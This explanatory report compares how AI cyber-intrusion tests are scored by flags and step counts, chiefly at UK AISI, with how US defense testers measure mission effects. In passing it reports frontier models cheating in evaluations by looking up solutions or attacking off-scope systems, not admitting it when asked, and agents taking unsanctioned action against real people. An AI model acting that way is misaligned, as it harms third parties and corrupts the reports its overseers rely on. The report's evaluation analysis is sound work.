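# Judging AI cyber intrusions by tasks completed or by their effect on an organization's mission

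## Two ways to report what an intrusion achieved

Companies and armed forces pay people to break into their computer systems to learn what a hostile intruder might do. In the past few years, AI developers and governments have begun testing AI agents in the same role to learn what attackers could do with them. An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools and act over many steps without a person directing each one.

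People who test AI models usually count the secret strings found, tasks solved or attack stages completed. US defense testers assess how an intrusion affected the mission, meaning the work an organization or unit must do, such as flying a surveillance sortie or dispatching orders. Nobody has settled which measure should guide decisions about AI models. According to the US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), there are no widely accepted frameworks for judging how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive cyber tasks.

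### How a test runs

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. Each agent consists of a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a harness, the program that carries the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. Every agent used the same attacking machine, equipped with the tools of Kali Linux, a software collection that professional penetration testers use. Some targets were single web applications. Others were cyber ranges, closed networks that imitate real ones and on which attacks can run safely. On a range, the agent started from a foothold, a position inside or next to the system, and in the hardest setting it was given only that machine's address.

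Each agent could take up to 150 actions on a web application or 500 on a range, with a two-hour limit for either. It made three attempts, and the testers' software reset the target after each one so that the agent started from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, sets its limits in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

The repeats matter because the same agent behaves differently from one attempt to the next. On one range, GPT-5.5 found a vulnerable message server. In one attempt it tried an exploit from a standard toolkit and failed, while in another it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine.

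Scores also depend on the token budget and any hints the agent receives, so both should be reported with the score. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks to compare models from different years, and it acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this cap understates what the models can do. When Liu and colleagues told the agent which pages of a web application were vulnerable, and in what way, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0%.

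### Flags, success rates and step counts

A flag is a secret string that testers plant in a system. An agent that produces it proves that it reached a given point. Flags come from capture-the-flag contests between human hackers. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from four such contests. Because many were too hard for the agents of that time, it splits each task into subtasks to measure partial progress.

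Other planted evidence serves the same purpose. Liu and colleagues check an attack on a database by testing whether it can read a random string stored there. On their ranges, they check for a marker in a folder that ordinary user accounts can reach, or in one reserved for the administrator if the task requires full privileges.

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of tries, but it depends on how repeated attempts are counted. On 110 web vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 scored 19.1% in a single attempt and 16.1% as an average over three. If a vulnerability counts as solved when any of the three attempts found it, the figure is 28.2%. The highest figure suits an attacker who can retry freely, and the single-attempt figure suits one whom defenders will remove after detecting the first failed attempt.

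The fraction also depends on which attempts and findings the researchers count. Claude Opus 4.7 refused on safety grounds to continue in 12 range attempts, and the researchers left those attempts out of its rate. That is reasonable for measuring skill, but less so for predicting what a criminal would get out of the model. The scoring rules also gave no credit for real flaws that agents found but nobody had planted or listed, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular AI application.

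For a step count, evaluators divide an attack into ordered steps and record how far the agent gets. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the average number of steps completed over ten runs, plotted against the tokens used. Ten runs that all stall at step 16 give the same average as five complete runs and five that never start. For some models, AISI also publishes the number of complete runs, which distinguishes these cases. The step count alone doesn't show whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

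Flags, success rates and step counts are all task completion scores. They measure what the attacker accomplished, but not how the intrusion affected the target's work.

### Five levels of outcome

Listing the possible results of an intrusion in order makes the difference easier to see. The example here is an invented wholesaler that supplies medical clinics. Its mission is to ship orders from its warehouse.

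| Level of outcome | At the wholesaler | Which result stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a system | The intruder can use a clerk's account | Many flags; a marker in an ordinary user's folder |
| Control of a system | The intruder has administrator rights on the order server | A marker in the administrator's folder; a step count that ends in network takeover |
| Effect on a function | The order database stops answering | A step count whose last step is a disruption |
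| Effect on the mission | Orders stop leaving the warehouse | A measured mission effect |
| Harm to people or property | A clinic runs out of supplies | None of these scores; it takes evidence from outside the test |

A mission effect is the measured or estimated loss in an organization's ability to carry out its mission, whether the attack or the response to it caused the loss. The response counts because an administrator who disconnects the order server after an alarm stops dispatch, just as an intruder who disabled the server would.

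One level also does not necessarily lead to the next. An intruder who controls every machine may do nothing with that control. The database may be down all morning without delaying any parcels if the warehouse can work from printed lists.

The speaker in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the institute builds its test networks, said that ranges should measure effects other than finding hidden information (flags). But the attack chain in "The Last Ones" runs from reconnaissance to full network takeover, so it ends before the attacker uses that control to affect the organization's mission.

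### One intrusion, two reports

Suppose evaluators copy the wholesaler's network into a range, plant one flag on each of ten machines, and hire people to process orders on it as the real staff would. An agent starts from the clerk's computer. By 11 a.m. it has seven flags, including the one on the order server, and while exploring that server it overwrites the database, so packing stops. The staff restore the previous night's backup, and parcels start moving again at 2 p.m.

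An AI evaluator might report this intrusion as "7 of 10 flags", while a tester focused on the organization's mission might write "order dispatch stopped for three hours, restored from backup".

A reader learns nothing about the three hours from "7 of 10 flags". The score would be the same if the seven flags were on office machines that nobody needs before Friday, or if a security team was watching and about to cut the connection. The three missing flags might have been on the payroll system or on a printer. But the flag score is easy to check, a program can compute it without anyone's judgment, and the evaluators can repeat the run fifty times and compare the results with those of last year's model.

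The wholesaler's managers can act on the dispatch line, but it doesn't show how the agent got in or whether it is still there, because restoring a database does not lock out an intruder who has the administrator's password. It also doesn't show that the morning's orders, entered after the backup, were lost. If the agent had copied the whole customer file and changed nothing, dispatch would have lost zero hours, and the report would look like good news unless the stated mission included protecting customer data.

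The three-hour stoppage depended on the wholesaler's backups as well as on the agent. The same agent typing the same commands might have stopped work for twenty minutes if the wholesaler had hourly backups, or for a week if it had none. An evaluator can't calculate the three hours from the seven flags, or the reverse, and so has to measure both if both are wanted.

### Capability and risk

Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, while risk concerns what is likely to result. NIST, the US standards agency, defines risk as a measure of how far a possible event threatens a person or organization, typically based on how much harm the event would do and how likely it is. That harm includes damage to an organization's mission and functions.

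The simplest such function is a product. If intruders try the wholesaler *n* times a year, each attempt stops dispatch with probability *p*, and a stoppage lasts *c* hours, the expected loss is *n* × *p* × *c* hours a year. With two attempts a year, a one-in-ten chance of success and three-hour stoppages, the expected loss is 0.6 hours a year. A better model might double *p*, which raises the loss to 1.2 hours. Or it might make attacks so cheap that the wholesaler faces twenty attempts a year, which raises the loss to 6 hours even though the agent is no more skilled.

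A task completion score helps estimate *p*, but only to the extent that the range resembles the wholesaler. It provides no information about *c*, and little about *n* unless the evaluators also report what a run costs. Lukošiūtė and Swanda make much the same argument in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025). They argue that a capability test only partly captures how often a harmful event will happen, since practical obstacles may keep attackers from using the capability. They also note that the consequences vary widely from one capability to another.

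Likelihood also depends on who is attacking. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures an actor on a ladder below a gate, the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible. A state agency already has most of the rungs, a novice has few, and the model adds some. The evaluator should measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to the gate. This is usually called uplift, the extra success or lower cost that an attacker gains by using an AI model. A solved task shows that the model can supply a rung, but the attacker may have had that rung already.

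Developers do draw conclusions about risk from task scores. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, bases its assessment partly on capture-the-flag challenges. The model scored level with or below other open models, and the report uses this to support a "moderate" level of cyber risk. It also notes that the tests included no full corporate-style environment with realistic networks and security controls. The comparison is good evidence for the narrower claim that one more such model adds little if attackers can already download something as capable. But a "moderate" rating is a claim about how much harm to expect, which the tests did not measure, so the scores are poor evidence for it.

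David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, is harsher. He told Axios that current tests cover only the "bare bones fundamentals of capabilities" and come nowhere near measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Slater's company sells attack testing by AI agents, so he has a commercial reason to find fault with public benchmarks. But AISI, which has no such product, also says its evidence does not show how these capabilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

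### Testing the system or testing the attacker

Mission effects look like the obvious remedy, and the US military has methods for assessing them, but defense tests evaluate the system under attack. For example, the exercise in the Department of War's *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide V3.1s1* (2026) explores how cyberattacks would affect the ability of US systems to carry out their missions, so that engineers can fix weaknesses early. An AI evaluation uses the network only to measure what the attacking model can do, and if the result is alarming, the developer has to change or restrict the model.

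*Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), a Department of War instruction in force since July 15, governs how the US military tests its own cyber weapons, including AI-enabled ones. Its list of test considerations includes reliability, detectability and damage to the target, and evaluators must document the conditions under which a tool would fail to meet mission requirements. These considerations are closer to what an AI evaluator needs, and they include detectability, which a flag count does not measure. But the mission is that of the commander who uses the weapon, and the instruction does not require evaluators to measure how many hours of work the target loses.

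An AI evaluator who borrows the defense approach therefore has to hold the system fixed and vary the attacker. At the wholesaler, that means keeping the same network, foothold, staff and nightly backup while testing a novice working alone, then the novice with last year's model, then the novice with the new one. If dispatch never stops in the first two cases but stops for three hours in the third, and repeated tests give the same result, the evaluator has evidence of uplift measured in lost work. A single three-hour stoppage with no comparison might only show that the wholesaler should back up its database more often. The staff are the hardest part to hold fixed, because people who have been through the first attack will recognize the second one sooner.

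## The UK AI Security Institute's tests: flags captured and steps completed

AISI tests models on networks where nobody works, so there are no staff to remember the last attack. Every attempt, including those by later models, uses the same machines with the same weaknesses. Some of the tests are short hacking tasks, each with a flag to capture at the end. The others take place on a small set of cyber ranges, where an agent has to carry out a long attack and AISI counts the steps it completes.

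### The narrow tasks

Each task in the suite tests a particular skill in a self-contained setup. An agent might have to break an encryption scheme, attack a website, or work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. The suite had 95 tasks in spring 2026 and 96 by July. Two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped AISI build the advanced tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

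AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. The lowest tier, "technical non-expert", suits someone like a data analyst, who knows computers but little about hacking. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years in cybersecurity, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. For comparisons with older models, AISI uses 70 of the tasks: 18 non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and only 8 from the expert tier, which matters most for the newest models.

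Models have improved quickly on these tiers. In early 2024 they completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks, and by December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they completed about half. No model had solved an expert task before April 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 solved 99% of practitioner tasks and 71.4% of expert tasks. On the expert tier, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

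AISI makes five attempts at each advanced task, and all four of those percentages would fit a set of 21 expert tasks. If so, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by only three attempts out of 105, which is well within the margin of error. A few weeks earlier, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave Mythos Preview an expert score of 73%, which would have ranked it above GPT-5.5.

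The token budget matters more than differences of this size. AISI allows up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the advanced tasks, twenty times the 2.5 million cap it uses for comparisons over several years. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is a little over four doublings, so a model that looks mediocre with the smaller budget can look formidable with the larger one.

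AISI also converts pass rates into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. With 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The horizon also depends on the token budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the strongest models from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend for models of the past year about 60% steeper, so the apparent speed of progress depends partly on the budget evaluators choose.

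The human completion times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. As of May 2026, only six tasks took a person eight hours or more, and the longest took 12, so a time horizon of 14 hours is partly an extrapolation.

### The two ranges

Even an expert task tests a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion links dozens of actions across many machines. AISI built its ranges to test models on such sequences. It first published results from two of them in early 2026, after testing seven models. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, by SpecterOps, a security company that sells ranges for AI evaluation, includes the institute's thanks to the company for helping design and build the ranges.

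"The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network with four subnets, or separate sections. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. It has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, reverse engineer software, and steal credentials and use them to move from one machine to the next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as taking sensitive data from a protected internal database, and groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

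"Cooling Tower" has only seven steps and simulates an industrial control system, which is a computer system that runs physical equipment. An agent has to get through ordinary office IT before it can reach the industrial part.

AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on both ranges. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that none of them could complete it.

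The table gives the main results on The Last Ones at the full budget. The last column is a 95% Wilson interval for the true completion rate, calculated from the number of attempts.

| Model and date of result | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
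| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | about 22 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | not published as a number | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Strongest US models in the Kimi K3 comparison | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 | 40–89% for 7 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI first reported two complete runs in ten for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, then three in its May post. In the same post, AISI reported the first completions of Cooling Tower, by the newer version of Mythos Preview in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview had both failed to complete it.

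The most recent results come from a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights, meaning that anybody could download and run it. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, had reached step 11 on average. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range.

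These numbers do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. None of the range results above includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since released and rates as "Critical" for cyber capability.

AISI has been building new ranges. In July it compared a new range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs, but stopped when some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* contains no scores from the new range. AISI has also said since April that it would add ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but none of its posts through October 26, 2026 announces results from one.

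### Where the ranges end

The Last Ones ends in network takeover, which falls under "control of systems", one of the five levels of outcome. Taking data from the protected database adds no mission effect, because no organization on the range depends on keeping that data secret.

Cooling Tower looks like a better candidate for a higher level because it imitates equipment that does physical work. If its seventh step halts or alters the simulated process, a complete run affects a function. AISI's posts report that the model completed the range, but they give no change in temperature, flow or anything else a plant operator would watch. The published evidence therefore supports a claim about finishing an attack on an industrial control system, but not a claim about physical effects. Even a simulated shutdown would fall short of the mission level, since there is no plant output to lose and no operator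 who might switch to manual control.

AISI also acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that it doesn't penalize an agent for actions that would set off an alarm. The agent starts with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI add that The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path, so a way through always exists. Given these limits, AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself once it has access.

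AISI's scores include no penalty for setting off alarms. An agent that noisily probes every machine in a subnet gets the same step count as one that touches only the machine it needs, though on a defended network the first agent might lose its connection within minutes. The noisier agent could even score higher if probing widely is the quicker way through an unguarded network.

### What a step count hides

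An attack with fewer steps is not necessarily shorter or easier. In May the same version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts and the 7-step range, Cooling Tower, in only three of ten. If every step on a range were equally hard and success on one step did not affect the next, those results would imply a success rate of about 98.4% per step on The Last Ones (0.984^32 ≈ 0.6) and about 84.2% per step on Cooling Tower. A Cooling Tower step would then have stopped the agent roughly ten times as often as a step on The Last Ones. These assumptions are crude, and with ten attempts on each range the ratio is very uncertain.

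Steps within one range also differ. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. Most of the difference between the two models appears after that point, but the average gives each of the first eleven steps the same weight as the step that stopped GLM-5.2.

Because the steps come in a fixed order, an early failure also hides how well the model would have done on later ones. The clearest case was Cooling Tower, where the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT sections and never had a proper chance at the industrial ones. AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, but a reader who saw only a low score on an "industrial control system range" would very likely have concluded that it was.

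When AISI reports both the average number of steps and the number of complete runs, readers can calculate the average for the incomplete runs. Mythos Preview's first ten runs averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. Three complete runs account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged just under 18. Kimi K3 averaged 17 with one complete run, which leaves about 15 for each of the other nine. The models' incomplete runs differ by only two or three steps on average, so most of the five-step gap between their overall averages comes from how often each model completed the attack.

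The test's designer decides what counts as a step. If AISI had divided the opening reconnaissance into more steps, every model's average would go up without any model becoming more skilled. Grouping the steps into nine milestones helps, because readers can understand a milestone such as full takeover without seeing the list of steps. But the designer still chooses the steps, and they may not be the ones that matter to the organization under attack.

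### What ten runs can support

Ten attempts are few. If a model completes a range *k* times in *n* attempts, the observed rate is *p* = *k*/*n*, and the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. A Wilson interval is a standard way to say how much. For 95% confidence it runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

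With three completions in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. With six in ten, the range is 31% to 83%, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the earlier version in three of ten. If two equally capable models completed nine of twenty runs between them, with ten attempts each, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. The completion counts by themselves are therefore weak evidence that the newer version is better at The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result and other tests strengthen the case for improvement.

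The results support UK AISI and CAISI's finding that Kimi K3 performs well below the leading US models. Kimi K3 had only one completion, compared with seven in ten attempts for another model. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The average step counts also support the finding.

One complete run in ten is enough to prove that a model can take over this network without help, even if the other nine fail. If all ten runs fail, the model's true success rate could still be as high as about 28%, so "could not complete the range" may only mean that the evaluators stopped too soon. An attacker with enough time and money could keep trying after ten.

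Ten runs are too few to give a usable probability for a risk estimate. If the wholesaler faces two attacks a year and loses three hours of dispatch to each successful one, its expected loss is about 0.7 hours a year at an 11% chance of success and 3.6 hours at 60%. A manager deciding what to spend on backups would want to know which figure is closer. A hundred runs with thirty completions would narrow the interval to between 22% and 40%, but the estimate would still apply only to the network tested, The Last Ones.

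AISI has even less data on older models. For Claude Opus 4.5 and two others, it made fifteen runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. It ran GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only up to 10 million. A trend line through all these models therefore combines samples of different sizes and leaves out the oldest models at higher budgets. AISI acknowledges that its samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

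### What task scores do well

The scores are still useful despite these limits, and they should be compared with other practical measurements rather than an ideal one. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that the institute committed early to automated tests because it often gets only a short time with a new model before release.

Automated tests are also cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's short tasks cost about $10 per run on average in early 2026, and no run cost more than $60. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. Hiring people to process orders at a simulated wholesaler for every attempt would cost more.

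Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has proposed reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a model cost $85 a run and finished three times in ten, each network takeover would cost about $280 in computing. Unlike a pass rate alone, this figure helps estimate how many attacks a criminal could afford to launch. For a fair figure, evaluators have to calculate it at several token budgets, because almost nothing succeeds with too few tokens, and with too many the agent spends money on runs it has already ruined.

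The speed of testing also matters, because a model's weights can't be withdrawn once they are public. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on July 23. A test that needed a copy of a working organization, trained staff and a defending team would probably not have been ready before the weights were due.

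Above all, AISI can give old and new models the same tests. On the narrow tasks, it found that the best open-weight models it had tested by July 2026 trailed the best closed ones by four or five months. On the ranges, the lag was up to seven months. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Tracking this change takes a fixed set of tasks, a fixed budget and a record going back years, and mission-based tests have nothing comparable for AI models so far. For comparing models' capabilities or tracking how fast attackers' tools are improving, a crude test repeated consistently can be more useful than a realistic test run once.

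### Saturation

A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as models improve, however. By February 2026, every leading model was solving all of AISI's basic tasks. By May, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had success rates close to 100% on the six longest tasks, even under the 2.5-million-token cap. AISI first used the cap to keep results comparable, but now also needs it to calculate a time horizon, because success rates without it are too high.

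This is saturation. Once models approach a benchmark's maximum score, the benchmark can no longer measure how much better one is than another. Saturation has already misled people. After the release of GPT-5.5, several comparisons put it level with Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, some of those comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. But many of the benchmarks were also near their ceiling, so they could not show that the later version was much better at writing exploits, as newer, harder benchmarks did. Stanford warned in its 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years ...", which Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes.

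This happened to challenges from RAND, a US research organization, in less than a year. RAND first gave a set of capture-the-flag challenges to people, some of them novices and some with technical backgrounds. The participants could use the leading chatbots of August 2025 and had eight hours for the harder challenges. They mostly struggled, and almost nobody solved the harder ones. Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to their results.

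The team then reran the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for a total cost of less than $20 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and the person in charge did little beyond stepping in when a process hung.

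The retest is strong evidence that these challenges no longer separate experts from novices, but weaker evidence of uplift in the sense that matters for risk. The first study compared people with and without AI, while the second had no human participants. The second also used newer models and replaced a chatbot that gives advice with an autonomous agent, so it can't separate the effects of those two changes. The result shows what someone who can install Claude Code could achieve with it on these targets. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. That is plausible, but the challenges used planted weaknesses in passive targets and didn't test attacks on live systems. The researchers also note that testing only attackers leaves out whatever AI does for defenders.

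The testers also noticed one model continuing from where a different model had stopped on the same target, which saved it time and money. Real attackers could benefit in the same way if an organization only partly repairs its systems after an intrusion. Evaluators also have reason to reset every target between attempts, because otherwise the second model gets credit for the first one's work.

Like the short tasks, the ranges are becoming too easy for the strongest models. Scores on The Last Ones have reached an average of 28.5 out of 32 steps and seven completions in ten attempts, which leaves little room for models to score higher. AISI predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models. Sperisen and colleagues also call for active defenders, but they acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results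 depend on how good the defenders are.

Harder tasks can also restore the ability to rank models, for a while. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers testing done with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 (38%) of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a suite built on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34 (15%). The difference is clear, and there is plenty of room for later models to score higher. But using harder tasks doesn't move the result any higher on the levels of outcome.

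### Shortcuts to the flag

Evaluators usually take a captured flag as proof that the agent used the skill the task was meant to test, but that inference has become less reliable. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, AISI used a language model to check the records of its cyber tests for actions that broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that wasn't the target.

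All five models in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs, unprompted. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The other rates were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often. AISI thinks the differences are due more to how each company trains its models than to their capability.

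These are attempts, and AISI does not count how many would have produced a flag. Its staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability score, and to the best of their knowledge no published result includes a successful shortcut. The monitor can miss cases, so the true rates of attempted shortcuts may be higher. When asked, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

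How much a shortcut undermines a score depends on what AISI wants to measure. A flag copied from a published solution is no evidence that a model can reverse engineer a program. The rules of the exercise matter less for estimating what a criminal could achieve, since real attackers also look things up and aren't told which machines are off limits. But a shortcut through the testing equipment is no evidence of the risk to the wholesaler, which doesn't have that equipment.

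The finding also weakens the main advantage of task scores, which is that a program can check a flag instantly. Somebody now has to check how the agent got the flag, and AISI says that this work slows down its results. The same behavior seriously disrupted an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. An evaluator with a week before a model's release has to choose between doing more runs, which narrows the interval, and reading more of them, which shows whether the successes were real.

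## How US defense cyber tests record mission effects

US defense testers, unlike AISI, have to find out whether a unit that relies on a new ship, aircraft or command system could still carry out its mission while that system's computers are under attack. Their main method is the adversarial assessment, in which a team portraying a real threat attacks the system while its users try to do their work.

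The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose Pentagon office oversees realistic testing of new systems, sets the rules. DOT&E's current guidance is the Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook, from early 2025. The guidebook includes a checklist of the data to collect in an adversarial assessment, according to the *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025) from OPTEVFOR, the Navy's test force. DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014) had already described the assessment and listed the minimum data.

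### Attackers, users and defenders

Testing has two phases. In the cooperative phase, testers examine the system openly, with its owners' help. They read documents, inspect equipment, interview staff, scan for weaknesses and try to crack passwords. For each attack technique, they record where it started, whether it worked, how long it took and how difficult it was. DOT&E uses three grades of difficulty, ranging from "low", for techniques that someone with no formal training or support could carry out, to "high", for those that take state-of-the-art training and the resources of an organization such as a national government. These records resemble AISI's task scores and tiers.

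The adversarial phase adds representative operators, who use the system for a representative mission on an operational network with its normal traffic. Defenders also take part, both on site and from the organizations that monitor the network remotely. The National Security Agency must certify the attackers, who imitate a threat that intelligence agencies have validated. DOT&E tells them to exploit weaknesses fully enough to cause mission effects.

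Attackers need to know what a mission depends on in order to target it. Navy planners start with a list of critical components, whose loss or manipulation would harm the system's ability to support its mission. They work through the list with the engineers, asking what would happen if each component slowed down, stopped or gave false information. Then they trace a path to each component from the places where an attacker could gain a foothold. The test objectives specify the effect to achieve, and the attacking team chooses the methods. OPTEVFOR also relies on a test director who knows the mission, because the planner is usually a cyber specialist who may know nothing about it.

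DOT&E counts the users, maintainers, training and procedures as part of the system, along with the hardware and software. So a ship is harder to stop if its crew can navigate by paper chart after losing the electronic one, much as printed lists made the wholesaler's warehouse harder to stop.

DOT&E also reports that attacking teams in its tests consistently have difficulty degrading critical missions when well-trained people actively defend a network built on "zero trust" ideas. Such a network doesn't trust a user or device merely for being inside it. Although this finding doesn't show how a current AI agent would do against the same defenders, it is a good reason not to treat a score on The Last Ones, which has no defenders, as a forecast for a well-defended network.

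DOT&E also wants the assessment to show how a system's vulnerability changes with the attacker's experience. AI evaluators need a similar comparison to measure uplift. In DOT&E's assessments, a certified team of professionals has to play the beginner and can only guess where a real one would get stuck. AI evaluators could recruit real beginners and give the model to half of them.

### What the testers record

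DOT&E's 2014 list of minimum data has five headings. The table's last column applies them to the invented attack on the medical wholesaler, with some details added.

| Heading | What testers record | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Each attack activity: starting point, technique, target, aim, difficulty, time taken, success or failure | From the clerk's computer, the agent takes over the order server at 10:30 and overwrites the database at 11:00 |
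| Detect | How long defenders took to detect each intrusion, gain in privileges or exploitation, and how they noticed it | 50 minutes for the server takeover; a packer phoned the IT desk at 11:20 |
| React | Each defensive action, who took it, how long it took and whether it worked; time to contain each detected intrusion | An administrator disconnects the clerk's computer at 11:45 |
| Restore | Time to restore mission capabilities after each loss, and the means used | Three hours, from the previous night's backup |
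| Mission effects | Reduction in measures of mission performance, or a rating by experts | 250 parcels shipped by 5 p.m. instead of the usual 400 |

The first row covers both attack activity and protection, since testers judge protection by whether each attack succeeded. On its own, this row is a detailed step count. AISI's published range results include no equivalent of the other four rows.

The times are useful because an attack on a defended network is partly a race. The agent stopped the warehouse 30 minutes after taking control of the order server. The defenders took 50 minutes to notice the takeover and another 25 to act, so they would have had to be more than 45 minutes faster to prevent the stoppage. If a newer model did the same damage in five minutes, its step count and success rate would be the same, but the defenders would have almost no chance of stopping it. In that case, hiring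 more people to watch the network may help the wholesaler less than better backups would.

Recording detection separately for each event also shows where the defense failed. Suppose the security team noticed the misuse of the clerk's account within five minutes but didn't know whom to call. A report that gave only the three-hour stoppage would leave this out, and the wholesaler might spend its money on more alarms.

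In the mission row, DOT&E includes delays as well as shortfalls in the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical mission data, so the theft of a customer file could count, as could a warehouse shutdown. For systems that mainly handle money, testers must also consider fraud, and DOT&E developed separate economic assessments for this.

### Measured and estimated effects

DOT&E prefers to measure a mission effect directly, using the performance parameters that evaluators already use to judge the system. Take an invented surveillance squadron whose evaluators count the share of flights that leave on time. If 18 of 20 flights leave on time in ordinary conditions and 12 of 20 leave on time under attack, the share falls from 90% to 60%. With *M*₀ for normal performance and *M*₁ for performance under attack, the proportional loss is

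(*M*₀ − *M*₁) / *M*₀ = (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.9, or one third.

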